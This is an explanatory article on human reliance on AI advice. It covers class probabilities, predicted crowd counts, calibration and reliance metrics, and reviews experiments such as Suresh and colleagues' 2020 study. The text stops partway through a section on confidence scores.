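# Do a Classifier's Probabilities or a Counter's Predicted Numbers Change How Laypeople Rely on AI Advice?

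## What the numbers mean and how reliance is measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final choice. For example, the system might suggest whether a lender should approve a loan, or identify a spotted cat in a photograph as a leopard. Many systems can also show the numbers the model computed to reach its recommendation, such as "leopard 62%, jaguar 30%" or, for a system that compares crowd sizes, "1,200 people in this photograph, 1,150 in that one".

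AI models make mistakes, so some systems show numbers with their advice in the hope that people will follow the well-supported recommendations and check the rest more carefully. But laypeople, meaning people without special training in the task or in AI, may instead follow all the advice more readily, including the mistakes. Researchers have run experiments on this since about 2020. Interpreting their results requires knowing what the numbers mean and how experimenters score a person's response to advice.

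### From an image to class probabilities

An image classifier is a model, usually a neural network, that sorts images into a fixed list of classes. It passes the pixels through many layers of arithmetic and ends with one raw score per class. Raw scores can be any size, positive or negative, which makes them hard to read. A last step, the softmax function, converts them into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

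p_i = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Here z_i is the raw score of class i, K is the number of classes, and exp(z) is the constant e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. The result, p_i, is the class probability. An invented example with three classes:

| Class | Raw score | exp(score) | Class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 2.05 | 7.77 | 0.62 |
| Jaguar | 1.32 | 3.74 | 0.30 |
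| Cheetah | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

The exponentials add up to 12.51, and 7.77 divided by 12.51 is 0.62. The system recommends the most probable class, leopard. The confidence score is the probability of the recommended class. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) uses this definition in its experiments.

The probabilities for the listed classes always add up to 1, so none is left for anything else. Given a photograph of a teapot, the classifier would still divide the probability among leopard, jaguar and cheetah, and might assign most of it to one of them.

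The list of probabilities can also cover more classes than the question asks about. *Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020) used a classifier with 1,000 classes but asked people to choose between two similar-looking animals, so only two of the probabilities mattered, and those two need not add up to 1. The recommendation is "leopard" whether leopard has 62% and jaguar 30%, or leopard has 4% and jaguar 3%, and only people who see the numbers can tell how weak the basis for that recommendation is.

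### From a photograph to a predicted count

Crowd counters work differently. In a dense crowd the heads overlap and many are only a few pixels wide, so finding them one by one is unreliable. The usual method estimates a density map instead: a grid laid over the photograph, with a number in each cell for how much of a person is there. To make training examples, people mark each head with a dot, and software then blurs each dot into a small smudge whose values add up to 1. A head might cover four cells with the values 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The network learns to produce such maps for new photographs, and the predicted count is the sum over all cells. Owusu and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Object Counting Across Modalities*, write it as

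ĉ = Σ_x Σ_y D(x, y)

where D(x, y) is the density in the cell at column x and row y. The total need not be a whole number.

Some models instead detect individual objects and count the detections whose scores pass a threshold, and models that handle both images and language can write a number as text. According to Farazi, Ciftler and colleagues (2026) in *CrowdCue*, density maps are still the standard for crowds. They report a mean absolute error of about 48 people per image for the best specialised counters of 2025 on ShanghaiTech A, a widely used set of crowd photographs. Mean absolute error is the average gap between the predicted and true counts, ignoring direction. They also trained a general vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for counting, and its error on the same set was about 70.

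The system runs the counter on both photographs and recommends the one with the larger total. This procedure does not produce a probability. Unlike a class probability, which expresses how likely an answer is to be right, a predicted count is a quantity with no indication of how far off it might be.

Predicted counts of 1,200 and 1,150 people don't show how likely the system is to be right about which photograph has the larger crowd. This is easy to overlook because the counts look precise. Suppose that each count has a random, bell-shaped error centered on zero with a standard deviation of 50 people, that the two errors are independent, and that nobody has a prior reason to think either crowd is larger. Then the photograph with the higher count has the larger crowd about 76% of the time. A system whose errors have a standard deviation of 200 could display the same two counts, but it would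 be right only about 57% of the time.

A counter could report a range around its predicted number. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, by Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020), gives the example of a predicted number of crimes shown as 943 ± 10, where the range is a 95% confidence interval. But *Crowd Counting with Decomposed Uncertainty* (2019) criticised the neural-network counters of its day for giving only point estimates. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments on AI advice, found only one recent study that gave people uncertainty information for a numerical prediction, while confidence scores for classifiers were far more common.

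### Calibration

A confidence score is useful only if it matches how often the model is right. This match is called calibration. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are right. A model is overconfident if only half of its answers at that confidence level are right, and underconfident if 90% are.

Softmax makes a model's outputs look like probabilities regardless of the quality of the raw scores, so it does not guarantee calibration. Some deep networks are prone to overconfidence. Researchers therefore have to check whether the probabilities match the outcomes. Zhang and colleagues found that their models' probabilities matched very well. Researchers usually summarize any mismatch as a single number, the expected calibration error.

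Calibration is also different from accuracy, as Bhatt and colleagues stress. If a set of photographs is half leopards and half jaguars, a model that gives each animal a 50% probability every time is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling them apart. Displayed scores can help people sort good advice from bad only if they are calibrated and vary from case to case.

A counter's 95% intervals are calibrated if about 95% of them contain the true number. Calibration doesn't apply to a count given without an interval, because the count comes with no estimate of its reliability.

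### Are the numbers explanations?

Much of the research on AI advice belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to make models' outputs understandable to people. Researchers disagree about whether a percentage makes an output easier to understand.

The best-known argument that probabilities matter little in explanations comes from *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey that draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and the social sciences. Miller argues that people explain events to each other by citing causes. One of the survey's main findings is labelled "Probabilities probably don't matter". Likelihood has some importance, but a statistical generalisation leaves people unsatisfied unless it comes with a cause. An output such as "Leopard, 62%" gives a likelihood without mentioning the animal's spots, build or habitat.

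Bhatt and colleagues make a similar but softer distinction between explanations, which give reasons for a model's behaviour, and uncertainty, which they call a "complementary form of transparency". Some participants quoted in *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020) took the same view. Zhang and colleagues tested confidence scores in one experiment and introduced local explanations in another. Local explanations show how much each feature of a case contributed to a prediction.

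Other researchers treat the numbers as a form of explanation. In *Explaining the Road Not Taken*, Shen and Huang (2021) sorted 218 papers on explaining language-processing models into 12 forms of explanation. One of the 12 is the confidence score, which accounts for only about 1% of the total. Suresh and colleagues presented class probabilities and predicted counts in short videos that they called explanatory information, alongside videos about the model's design, training data and performance.

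Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, argue that predicted outcomes can serve as explanations. Their system advised people on loans and showed how much money it predicted each option would make or lose. People want to know why the system recommends one option instead of the other, and they can see why from a predicted loss on the rejected option. Jakubik and colleagues call this a "why not" explanation. Their argument is hard for Miller's side to dismiss, because another of Miller's main findings is that good explanations are contrastive, since people ask why one thing happened instead of some particular alternative.

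Both camps are partly right, because they are talking about different steps. "The system chose the left photograph because 1,200 is more than 1,150" correctly and fully explains how the counts became a recommendation. It doesn't explain how the system got 1,200 from the photograph, which is the step where the mistakes happen. A growing line of work tries to explain the confidence score itself. *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (2023) proposes explaining the score with altered versions of a case, and *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) computes conditions on a case that guarantee a chosen level of confidence.

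The label hardly matters in an experiment, since people respond to the display whatever it is called. But it matters a good deal when reading the literature, because a finding about "explanations" may come from studies of heat maps or written reasons, and we can't assume it also applies to a percentage.

### Trust, reliance and the two common designs

Reliance is what a person does with advice, whereas trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with questionnaires. Somebody may rate a system highly and still overrule it, or distrust it and still follow its advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust ratings cannot be used to tell whether people rely on advice appropriately.

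Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following a wrong recommendation is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. Experimenters apply these definitions using the correct answer, which participants do not know. A person who follows a recommendation shown with 95% confidence makes a sensible choice, but experimenters still score it as overreliance if the recommendation is wrong.

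Experimenters deliver the advice in one of two ways. In the simpler design, the recommendation is on the screen from the start and the person gives a single answer. Most products that give advice probably work in a similar way. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) includes a version of this design, in which participants looked at a picture of a meal and chose an ingredient to replace, with a simulated AI's suggestions in view. In one condition, the line "The AI is X % confident in its suggestion" appeared whenever the AI was uncertain.

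The alternative, which psychologists call the judge-advisor design, is to ask for a first answer, then reveal the advice and allow a revision. Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 used some form of this design and 4 showed the advice from the start, with some papers using both. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used it with 27 people and a set of visual puzzles. Accuracy rose from 37.0% before any advice to 49.8% after the AI system's answer appeared, so the gain came from the advice and not from easy puzzles.

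A person's first answer, given before they see the advice, makes it possible to separate influence from coincidence. Suppose a person ignores all advice and is right 70% of the time on a two-option task. If the system is right 75% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the person's, the two will still agree in 60% of cases (0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30). *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that the outcome is not evidence of reliance when the first answer already matches the advice.

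That leaves the disagreements. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the system's answer. Two finer measures, which Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, set out with their formulas, split it by who was right:

- Relative AI reliance: among cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right, the share in which the person switches to the advice.
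- Relative self-reliance: among cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong, the share in which the person keeps the first answer.

Suppose a participant starts with a wrong answer and receives correct advice 40 times, switching in 30 of those cases, and starts with a right answer and receives wrong advice 20 times, keeping the original answer in 8. Relative AI reliance is 30/40, or 0.75, and relative self-reliance is 8/20, or 0.40. The switch fraction is 42/60, or 0.70, which combines 30 switches that corrected an error with 12 that introduced one.

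Papers do not always calculate overreliance over the same set of cases, so comparing their rates can be misleading. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses only cases where a person's initial answer differed from the AI's. An experiment that shows the advice immediately has to use every case where the advice was wrong, so its figures include errors that people would have made on their own. A control group without advice helps to estimate how many.

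Asking for a first answer also makes people think before they see the advice, which may itself change how they treat it. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* lists the practice among the interventions that affect how people reason. Results from this design may therefore make a display look better than it would in ordinary use, where it appears together with the question.

### Why agreement alone proves nothing

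Two rates can be calculated in either design, and most comparisons between displays use them. Agreement with correct advice is how often people give the recommended answer when it is right. Error recovery is how often people give the right answer when the recommendation is wrong. On a two-option task, error recovery is 100% minus overreliance. With more options it can be lower, because a person may reject the system's wrong answer and choose another wrong answer.

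Every case has either a right or a wrong recommendation, so the two rates determine how often people end up correct:

final accuracy = p × (agreement with correct advice) + (1 − p) × (error recovery)

where p is the share of recommendations that are correct. One group in a later study by Cohen and colleagues had 60% correct recommendations, 75.8% agreement with correct advice and 37.5% error recovery. The formula gives 0.6 × 75.8 + 0.4 × 37.5, or 60.5%, which is the accuracy that they report.

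In an invented experiment, people identify the animal in each of 100 photographs, choosing between two possible animals, with AI recommendations that are right for 60 photographs and wrong for 40. When they see only the recommendation, they follow 48 of the 60 right ones and overrule 24 of the 40 wrong ones, which makes 72 correct answers. When the display also shows class probabilities, they follow 54 of the right recommendations but overrule only 16 of the wrong ones. Overall agreement rises from 64% to 78% while accuracy falls from 72% to 70%, so researchers who reported only agreement would have considered the display a success.

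The conclusion also depends on p, how often the system is right. The next table varies only p. The change in people's behaviour is the same throughout, with agreement with correct advice rising from 80% to 90% and error recovery falling from 60% to 40%.

| Correct recommendations (p) | Overall agreement, without → with numbers | Final accuracy, without → with numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64% → 78% | 72% → 70% |
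| 70% | 68% → 81% | 74% → 75% |
| 90% | 76% → 87% | 78% → 85% |

Agreement rises in every row. Accuracy falls in the top row, barely changes in the middle one and rises by seven points in the last. It breaks even when the system is right two times in three. The table is a reason to be careful with headline accuracy, though it is not a forecast, because real people would probably adjust their behaviour to a better or worse system. Experimenters choose how often the system is right when they pick their test cases. Suresh and colleagues made half of the recommendations wrong, Cohen and colleagues 40% and Jakubik and colleagues a third. The same display could therefore look harmful in one laboratory and helpful in another, even if people used it the same way.

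By contrast, a display that helped people tell good advice from bad could improve accuracy substantially while barely changing overall agreement. Suppose that, with 60 correct recommendations out of 100, it raised agreement with correct advice from 80% to 90% and error recovery from 60% to 70%. Accuracy would rise from 72% to 82%, but overall agreement would rise only from 64% to 66%.

Jakubik and colleagues show that if a system is right in 66.7% of cases and people follow it in 66.7% of cases, their accuracy on a two-option task can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they reject.

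### Weight on advice

When the answer is itself a number, as in "how many people are in this photograph?", agreement is too crude. People seldom copy the advised figure exactly; they move some of the way towards it. Researchers then measure weight on advice, more often under the name "weight of advice", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift their answer towards the advice:

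weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advised estimate − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 800 people, sees a predicted count of 1,200 and settles on 1,000 has moved 200 of a possible 400, so the weight they gave the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. The weight can be calculated only if the person gives an estimate before seeing the advice, and it is undefined when that estimate equals the advice.

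Like agreement, the weight doesn't measure whether the advice made the person more accurate. The move from 800 to 1,000 has a weight of 0.5 whatever the true number is. It cuts the person's error from 350 to 150 if the true number is 1,150, but triples the error from 50 to 150 if the true number is 850.

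## An experiment with both animal probabilities and crowd counts

In 2020, Suresh and colleagues published an experiment that used class probabilities in one task and predicted counts in another. It had 175 adult participants and used real models, with a deliberately high share of wrong recommendations. People followed most of the advice, good and bad, and they followed it more on questions where they had watched a video of the model's numbers. This is limited evidence that the videos increased reliance, mainly because participants partly chose what to watch.

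### The tasks and the models

In the animal task, participants saw a photograph and chose which of two similar-looking animals it showed. The four pairs were leopards and jaguars, wild boars and hogs, beavers and marmots, and bullfrogs and tailed frogs. In the crowd task, they saw two photographs and chose the one with more people in it. There were four sets of these photographs, one from cameras around a plaza in Venice, one from the streets of Shanghai, and two from the web with different crowd densities. Suresh and colleagues wanted tasks for which people have some intuition but still make many mistakes, because people have little reason to rely on advice when a question is easy.

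The animal advice came from ResNet50, a standard image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The crowd advice came from a neural-network counter first published in 2016. The researchers tested the classifier on 100 labelled photographs for each pair of animals, and the counter on 100 random pairs of photographs from each set. The classifier gave the right animal the higher probability in 72% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair. The counter picked the larger crowd in 72% to 93% of cases.

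For each pair or set, the researchers picked four questions by hand, two that the model got right and two that it got wrong. Half of the recommendations participants saw were therefore wrong, although both models had scored at least 72% in testing.

The two wrong recommendations in each group of four also differed by design. One was a normal-looking error, where nothing about the picture or the model's output suggested a problem. For example, the classifier might give a high probability to the wrong animal. The other was an odd error, which the paper calls "abnormal". For odd errors in the animal task, the classifier gave very low and nearly equal probabilities to both animals. In the crowd task, at least one photograph was dark, blurry or marred by artefacts.

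### What participants saw

Each participant answered 16 questions per task, four under each of these treatments:

- no advice;
- the recommendation alone;
- the recommendation with four optional videos;
- the recommendation with the same four videos, all compulsory.

Animals or crowds were matched to treatments at random, so one person might judge leopards and jaguars without help and beavers and marmots with compulsory videos, while another did the reverse. Before each group of four questions, participants studied three solved examples. When advice was given, it was on the screen from the start, so the questions without advice serve as the control. The next question appeared as soon as participants clicked, and they received no feedback that could show them how often the model was wrong.

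The videos lasted 15 to 45 seconds each and had a voiceover and subtitles. One described the model's architecture, one its training data, and one its accuracy on similar pictures. The fourth, the number video, gave the model's output for the question on the screen, either the probabilities of the two animals or the predicted counts for the two photographs. The researchers made 32 number videos, one per question, whereas the other videos each covered a whole task or set. Under the compulsory treatment, people didn't have to rewatch the architecture video, but they had to watch a new number video for each question.

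### People followed most of the advice

Without advice, participants gave the same answer as the hidden recommendation about half the time, as expected at any skill level when half of the recommendations are wrong. When participants could see the recommendation, they agreed with it an average of 84.4% of the time for animals and 77.5% for crowds.

| Treatment | Agreement, animals | Agreement, crowds |
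|---|---|---|
| No advice | 50.7% | 50.4% |
| Recommendation alone | 82.4% | 73.9% |
| Optional videos | 84.6% | 76.7% |
| Compulsory videos | 86.1% | 81.9% |

The last three rows are calculated from the published averages and increases over the recommendation alone. Most of the change comes from the recommendation, which moved agreement by about 32 points for animals and 24 for crowds. Compulsory videos added 3.7 points for animals and 8.0 for crowds, but only the increase for crowds was statistically significant (p = 0.0073). The small increases with optional videos could easily be due to chance.

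Whether this helped depended on whether the model was right:

| | Accuracy, animals | Accuracy, crowds |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 58.7% | 71.9% |
| Correct recommendation | 90.7% | 90.4% |
| Wrong recommendation | 21.9% | 35.4% |

The rows with advice combine all three treatments that showed it. The questions with wrong advice were about as hard as the others. People without advice got 58.0% of the wrong-advice questions right for animals and 71.4% for crowds, almost the same as on the rest. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 36 percentage points in both tasks. The crowd result is more worrying, because people who would usually have picked the right photograph on their own picked the wrong one almost two times in three.

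Participants had some ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones. They disagreed with 28.7% of the wrong ones and 9.5% of the correct ones. Part of that gap would exist even without this ability, because wrong advice contradicts a person's own view more often. We can roughly remove this part by assuming that nobody abandons an answer the model supports. When the animal recommendation was correct, people got 40.6% of questions wrong without seeing it, and seeing it reduced that by 31.3 points, or 77%. When it was wrong, people got 58.0% right without seeing it, and seeing it reduced that by 36.1 points, or 62%. The equivalent figures for crowds are 65% and 50%. So in both tasks, people gave way to contradicting advice about 15 points more often when it was right. We can't attribute this difference to the numbers, because the averages include all the questions on which people saw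 no video.

People respond to chatbots in a similar way. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven reasoning puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. People without a chatbot got 45.8% right. Others could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to give either the correct answer or the tempting one. They got 71.0% right when it was set to give the correct answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the tempting one, even though they consulted it only about half the time. Much of the 2020 result is therefore probably a general response to advice, and we have to judge a display of numbers by what it adds to that response.

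### Watching the numbers

For each video, Suresh and colleagues compared agreement on questions where participants had watched it with agreement on questions where they had not. Agreement was higher in every comparison where participants had watched the video. The table shows which increases were significant.

| Video | Correct recommendation | Normal-looking error | Odd error |
|---|---|---|---|
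| Architecture | not significant | p = 0.0224 | not significant |
| Training data | not significant | p = 0.0264 | not significant |
| Accuracy on similar pictures | p = 0.0071 | p = 0.0012 | not significant |
| Probabilities or counts | p = 0.0061 | p = 0.0005 | not significant |

Among people who had watched the number video, agreement with correct advice was higher, but error recovery on normal-looking errors was lower.

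It can be sensible to follow a high probability that turns out to be misleading, so odd errors are a fairer test than normal-looking ones, at least for animals. When the model made an odd error about an animal, the video showed two tiny, nearly equal probabilities. Viewers should have inferred that the model had almost no basis for its choice and that they might as well rely on their own judgment. Yet on average, people who had watched the video were, if anything, slightly more likely to agree with these recommendations than people who hadn't.

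People who watched the architecture video, which showed no numbers, also followed more of the normal-looking errors. Knowing that a neural network passes an image through filters doesn't help someone decide whether a particular animal is a jaguar, so the result suggests that at least some of the effect has nothing to do with probabilities or counts. People may take any technical material as a sign that the system is competent, or those who watch videos may be more inclined to agree with it anyway.

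Written explanations had a partly similar effect in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Participants followed correct advice 69.9% of the time without explanations and 74.6% with them. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which was not significantly different. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped participants tell right advice from wrong, because the effect of explanations on following advice did not differ measurably between the two. The same caution applies to the number video, which was associated with more agreement when the model was right. That alone doesn't show that viewers understood the numbers.

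### Mathematical skill

Suresh and colleagues also gave participants a 22-question test, half on mathematics and logic and half on machine learning. They wrote their own test because no validated one existed. It proved more useful than self-ratings, since more of the people who called themselves experts in machine learning were in the lowest-scoring group than in either of the other two.

The scores divided participants into five groups. Before any advice, the groups were about equally good at the tasks, so initial skill doesn't explain the later differences between them. All five groups agreed with the model significantly more once they could see its recommendations. But the 19 people with high scores in both subjects coped better with wrong advice than every other group except the one with high mathematics and medium machine-learning scores. Wrong advice caused a statistically significant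 fall in these 19 people's accuracy only when the videos were compulsory. With so few people, the lack of a significant fall at other times is weak evidence that wrong advice had no effect on them.

Mathematical skill seemed to matter more than knowledge of machine learning. Among participants with medium machine-learning scores, those who were good at mathematics did significantly better on wrong recommendations with compulsory videos (p = 0.0096). The difference was not significant when they saw the recommendation alone. There were no significant differences between participants with low and medium machine-learning scores at the same level of mathematics.

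The results for the number video on odd errors are loosely consistent with this. The table shows whether error recovery was higher or lower among people who had watched the video.

| Mathematics and logic | Machine learning | People | Animals | Crowds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 59 | lower | lower (p = 0.0054) |
| Low | Medium | 33 | lower | lower |
| High | Low | 33 | higher | lower |
| High | Medium | 31 | higher (p = 0.0428) | higher |
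| High | High | 19 | higher | higher |

Of the ten differences, only the two with p-values were significant, and neither quite meets the threshold of 0.005 that a strict correction for ten comparisons would require. Still, all four results for people with low mathematics scores go the wrong way, and five of the six for people with high scores go the right way.

The first row is the most relevant to laypeople because its participants knew least about both subjects. Their only significant result was harmful. When a crowd photograph was visibly poor and the recommendation was wrong, those who had seen the predicted counts followed the recommendation more. For people who were good at mathematics, the animal probabilities may have served as a warning. The experiment was too small to settle this, and later researchers have studied numerical skill directly.

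### Did the videos cause the extra agreement?

The experiment randomly assigned which questions came with compulsory videos, so comparing those questions with ones that showed only the recommendation is a fair test of cause and effect. However, it tests all four videos together. The comparison for the number video alone is more specific, but it is weaker evidence of cause and effect because participants chose whether to watch when the videos were optional.

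The published tests seem to pool the two situations. They have 348 degrees of freedom, two fewer than twice the number of participants, which suggests that each person contributed one average for questions where they watched the number video and one for questions where they didn't. If so, the first average includes both questions where the researchers made people watch the video and questions where people chose to watch it.

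Participants chose whether to watch the videos, which could have biased the comparison upwards. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and followed more of its wrong answers. If such people were also more likely to open the videos in 2020, watchers would have agreed with the AI more even if the videos had no effect.

Letting participants choose which videos to open could also have biased the comparison downwards. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, analysed the answers of 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out, first alone and then with an AI suggestion. When the suggestion matched their first answer, people took only about half as long over their final one. If participants in the 2020 experiment mostly opened videos when a recommendation surprised them,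 the watched questions would have started with more disagreement, and the comparison would understate how persuasive the videos were. The averages don't show which bias was larger.

Compulsory viewing doesn't guarantee attention. The videos filled the screen and people could not skip ahead, but Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check whether anyone was looking. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one of their explanations, and 87% of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. The AI had agreed with everyone's first answer on that question, so participants had little reason to read closely. If a compulsory video has a weak effect, people may therefore have ignored the numbers. A strong effect may come from a general impression of expertise.

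The accuracy video could also explain some of the 8-point rise for crowds. It correctly reported the model's accuracy in testing, between 72% and 93%, but the model was wrong on half of the questions participants faced. Anyone who believed the video had a good reason to follow the advice, particularly in the animal task, where people alone scored 58.7%. Suresh and colleagues found no correlation between the accuracy a video stated and how much its viewers followed the model. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because every stated figure was high enough to make following the model look sensible.

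### Why the tasks don't compare probabilities with counts

Compulsory videos raised agreement significantly for crowds (by 8.0 points) but not for animals (3.7 points). This doesn't show that counts are more persuasive than probabilities, because a significant result in only one task doesn't establish a significant difference between the tasks, and the two increases are too close to make a difference clear without a direct test. Agreement in the animal task was also over 82% before anyone saw a video, so it had less room to rise.

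The odd errors also differed between the two tasks. For animals, the warning sign was in the probabilities, which people could see only by watching the video. For crowds, it was mostly in the photograph, where anyone could see it, and the predicted counts might look ordinary, so the video often had no useful information about odd errors. Suresh and colleagues suggest this as a reason the animal probabilities seemed to help the more mathematical groups slightly more than the counts did.

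Error recovery by type of error shows how tangled this is:

| | Normal-looking error | Odd error |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 15.4% | 28.4% |
| Crowds | 30.3% | 40.6% |

People recovered from odd errors significantly more often in both tasks. In the crowd task, they probably noticed that the photographs were bad. In the animal task, something about the photographs themselves probably made people doubt the advice. A photograph that confuses a classifier may contain clues that a person can use, or the wrong answer may look less plausible. The low probabilities are a less likely explanation, because these averages include people who never saw them, and watching the number video did not significantly change how often people followed such recommendations.

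People also recovered from both kinds of error more often in the crowd task than in the animal task. Suresh and colleagues suggest this was because the crowd task was easier. Participants were better at judging crowds on their own, so they had more correct answers to stick with.

A cleaner comparison would use the same crowd photographs and change only the display. For example, some people could see the two predicted counts, and others could see the probability that the left-hand crowd is larger.

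### Payment and education

Participants received a $10 gift card, and a few chosen at random received $25 or $50 more. Suresh and colleagues didn't pay for correct answers because they didn't want to encourage cheating, such as searching for the photographs online. But this meant that participants lost no money by answering carelessly, and following the model was the quickest way to finish.

Newer experiments have produced mixed results on how much payment matters. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about minor visual details in films. The AI advice was nearly always wrong, and in one version, with 853 participants, it appeared automatically, as it did in 2020. Paying people 10 cents for each right answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one doubled the share of correct answers among those who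 saw the advice, from 7% to 14%. It made no difference to people without advice, who got 27% right either way. So the money made people somewhat more willing to overrule the model, but they still did far worse than people who never saw its answers.

Shaw and Nave got a larger effect by combining payment with immediate feedback. Among people who consulted the chatbot, the rate of rejecting wrong answers rose from 20.0% to 42.3%, and they also followed slightly more of the correct ones. Their design can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. By contrast, in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an accuracy bonus did not reduce overreliance among raters who had AI assistance. It raised unassisted raters' accuracy only from 67.3% to 68.9%, which was not a significant change.

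People with something to lose would probably follow somewhat fewer wrong recommendations than the 2020 participants did. It is much harder to guess whether payment would change the effect of the number video. People who care about the answer might study the probabilities more closely, or ignore them and rely on their own judgement.

The participants were also unusually educated and young. About 82% had at least a four-year degree, 43% had a master's, professional or doctoral degree, and only 7% were over 44. The researchers recruited through email lists, Reddit and Facebook groups, and chose volunteers with a range of backgrounds and self-rated knowledge of machine learning. That is a sensible way to study expertise, but the overall averages don't describe the general public. If mathematical skill protects people from misleading numbers, a less educated group might do worse.

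### The same behaviour with a more accurate model

Because half the recommendations were wrong, the advice lowered average accuracy in both tasks. The mean of 90.7% and 21.9% is about 56% for animals, compared with 58.7% without advice. For crowds it is about 63%, compared with 71.9%. With the accuracy formula from the previous section, we can see what the same behaviour would give at other error rates:

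| Correct recommendations | Accuracy, animals | Accuracy, crowds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (as in the experiment) | 56% | 63% |
| 72% | 71% | 75% |
| 80% | 77% | 79% |
| 90% | 84% | 85% |

The first row shows what happened in the experiment. The other rows are calculated from the paper's averages, assuming that people would respond to right and wrong advice as they did in the experiment. On that assumption, advice starts to help once the model is right about 54% of the time for animals and 67% for crowds. Both models did better than that in every test the researchers ran, so the same participants would probably have benefited from the advice if they had seen a representative selection of photographs.

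At 80% accuracy, however, people with advice would do slightly worse than if they had followed every recommendation. Out of 100 animal questions, they would reject about 7 correct recommendations and avoid only about 4 of the 20 wrong ones. For crowds, they would reject about 8 correct recommendations and avoid about 7 errors, so the two would nearly cancel out.

The extra agreement from the videos also looks less bad when the model is more accurate. The overall average doesn't show whether the 8-point rise for crowds was the same for right and wrong recommendations. If it was, the gains and losses in the experiment would cancel and accuracy would not change. With a model that is right 80% of the time, the same rise would increase accuracy by almost 5 points, even if the videos had not made anyone better at spotting mistakes.

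The assumption that behaviour stays the same is reasonable for a single session without feedback, because people have little chance to learn how good the model is. It would be less safe for people who used a crowd counter every week.

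## A confidence score beside each recommendation

A confidence score is a single percentage next to the recommendation, such as "leopard, 62%", and is much simpler than the 2020 videos. When the score varies from case to case, people tend to follow high-scoring recommendations more often than low-scoring ones. But to be more accurate than if they had followed every recommendation, they have to beat the model on some of the low-scoring cases. In the best-known experiment, participants couldn't do this, and accuracy did not improve.

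### How the score is supposed to help

A confidence score can help people decide which recommendations to reject, if they use it as intended. A statement such as "this system is right 75% of the time" can't, because it applies equally to every recommendation. People are meant to look at the case first and form their own opinion, with some sense of how sure they are. They then follow the recommendation if its score is higher than their own certainty, and keep their own answer if it is lower. Someone who is 70% sure that a photograph shows a jaguar should switch to "leopard, 90%" but not to "leopard, 55%".

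Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, state this as a formal rule. The person should start following the model at the score c*, where

P(recommendation is right | score = c*) = c_h

and c_h is the person's own chance of being right. For a calibrated model, c* is the same as c_h. For an overconfident model it is higher.

The rule can raise accuracy only if the scores separate right recommendations from wrong ones. Li and Steyvers measure this as the chance that a randomly chosen right recommendation has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the scores are no better than chance at telling the two apart, and a value of 1 means every right recommendation has a higher score than every wrong one.

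The person also has to know something the model doesn't. In this invented example, two people have the same overall skill and use the same AI system, which gives half of its recommendations a score of 95% and half a score of 55%:

| | Accuracy at a score of 95% | Accuracy at a score of 55% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system alone | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Ann alone | 84% | 52% | 68% |
| Ben alone | 60% | 76% | 68% |
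| Ann, following only the high scores | 95% | 52% | 73.5% |
| Ben, following only the high scores | 95% | 76% | 85.5% |

Ben has what researchers call complementary knowledge. He does well on the photographs that the model often gets wrong, so he can use the score to decide when to rely on his own judgment. Ann struggles with those photographs too, and would have done slightly better by ignoring the score and following every recommendation.

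Li and Steyvers also derive how accurate a person could be by applying the rule perfectly:

accuracy = c_h × [θ × Φ(r) + (1 − θ) × Φ(r + d)] + θ × [1 − Φ(r)]

Here θ is the model's accuracy, and d is the distance between the average scores of right and wrong recommendations, in standard deviations on a log-odds scale. Φ(r) is the share of right recommendations that score below the switch point c*, and Φ(r + d) is the same share for wrong ones. The first term therefore covers the cases that people decide for themselves, and the second covers the right recommendations that they follow. The value of r comes from the other quantities:

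r = [logit(c_h) − logit(θ)] / d − d/2, with logit(x) = ln[x / (1 − x)]

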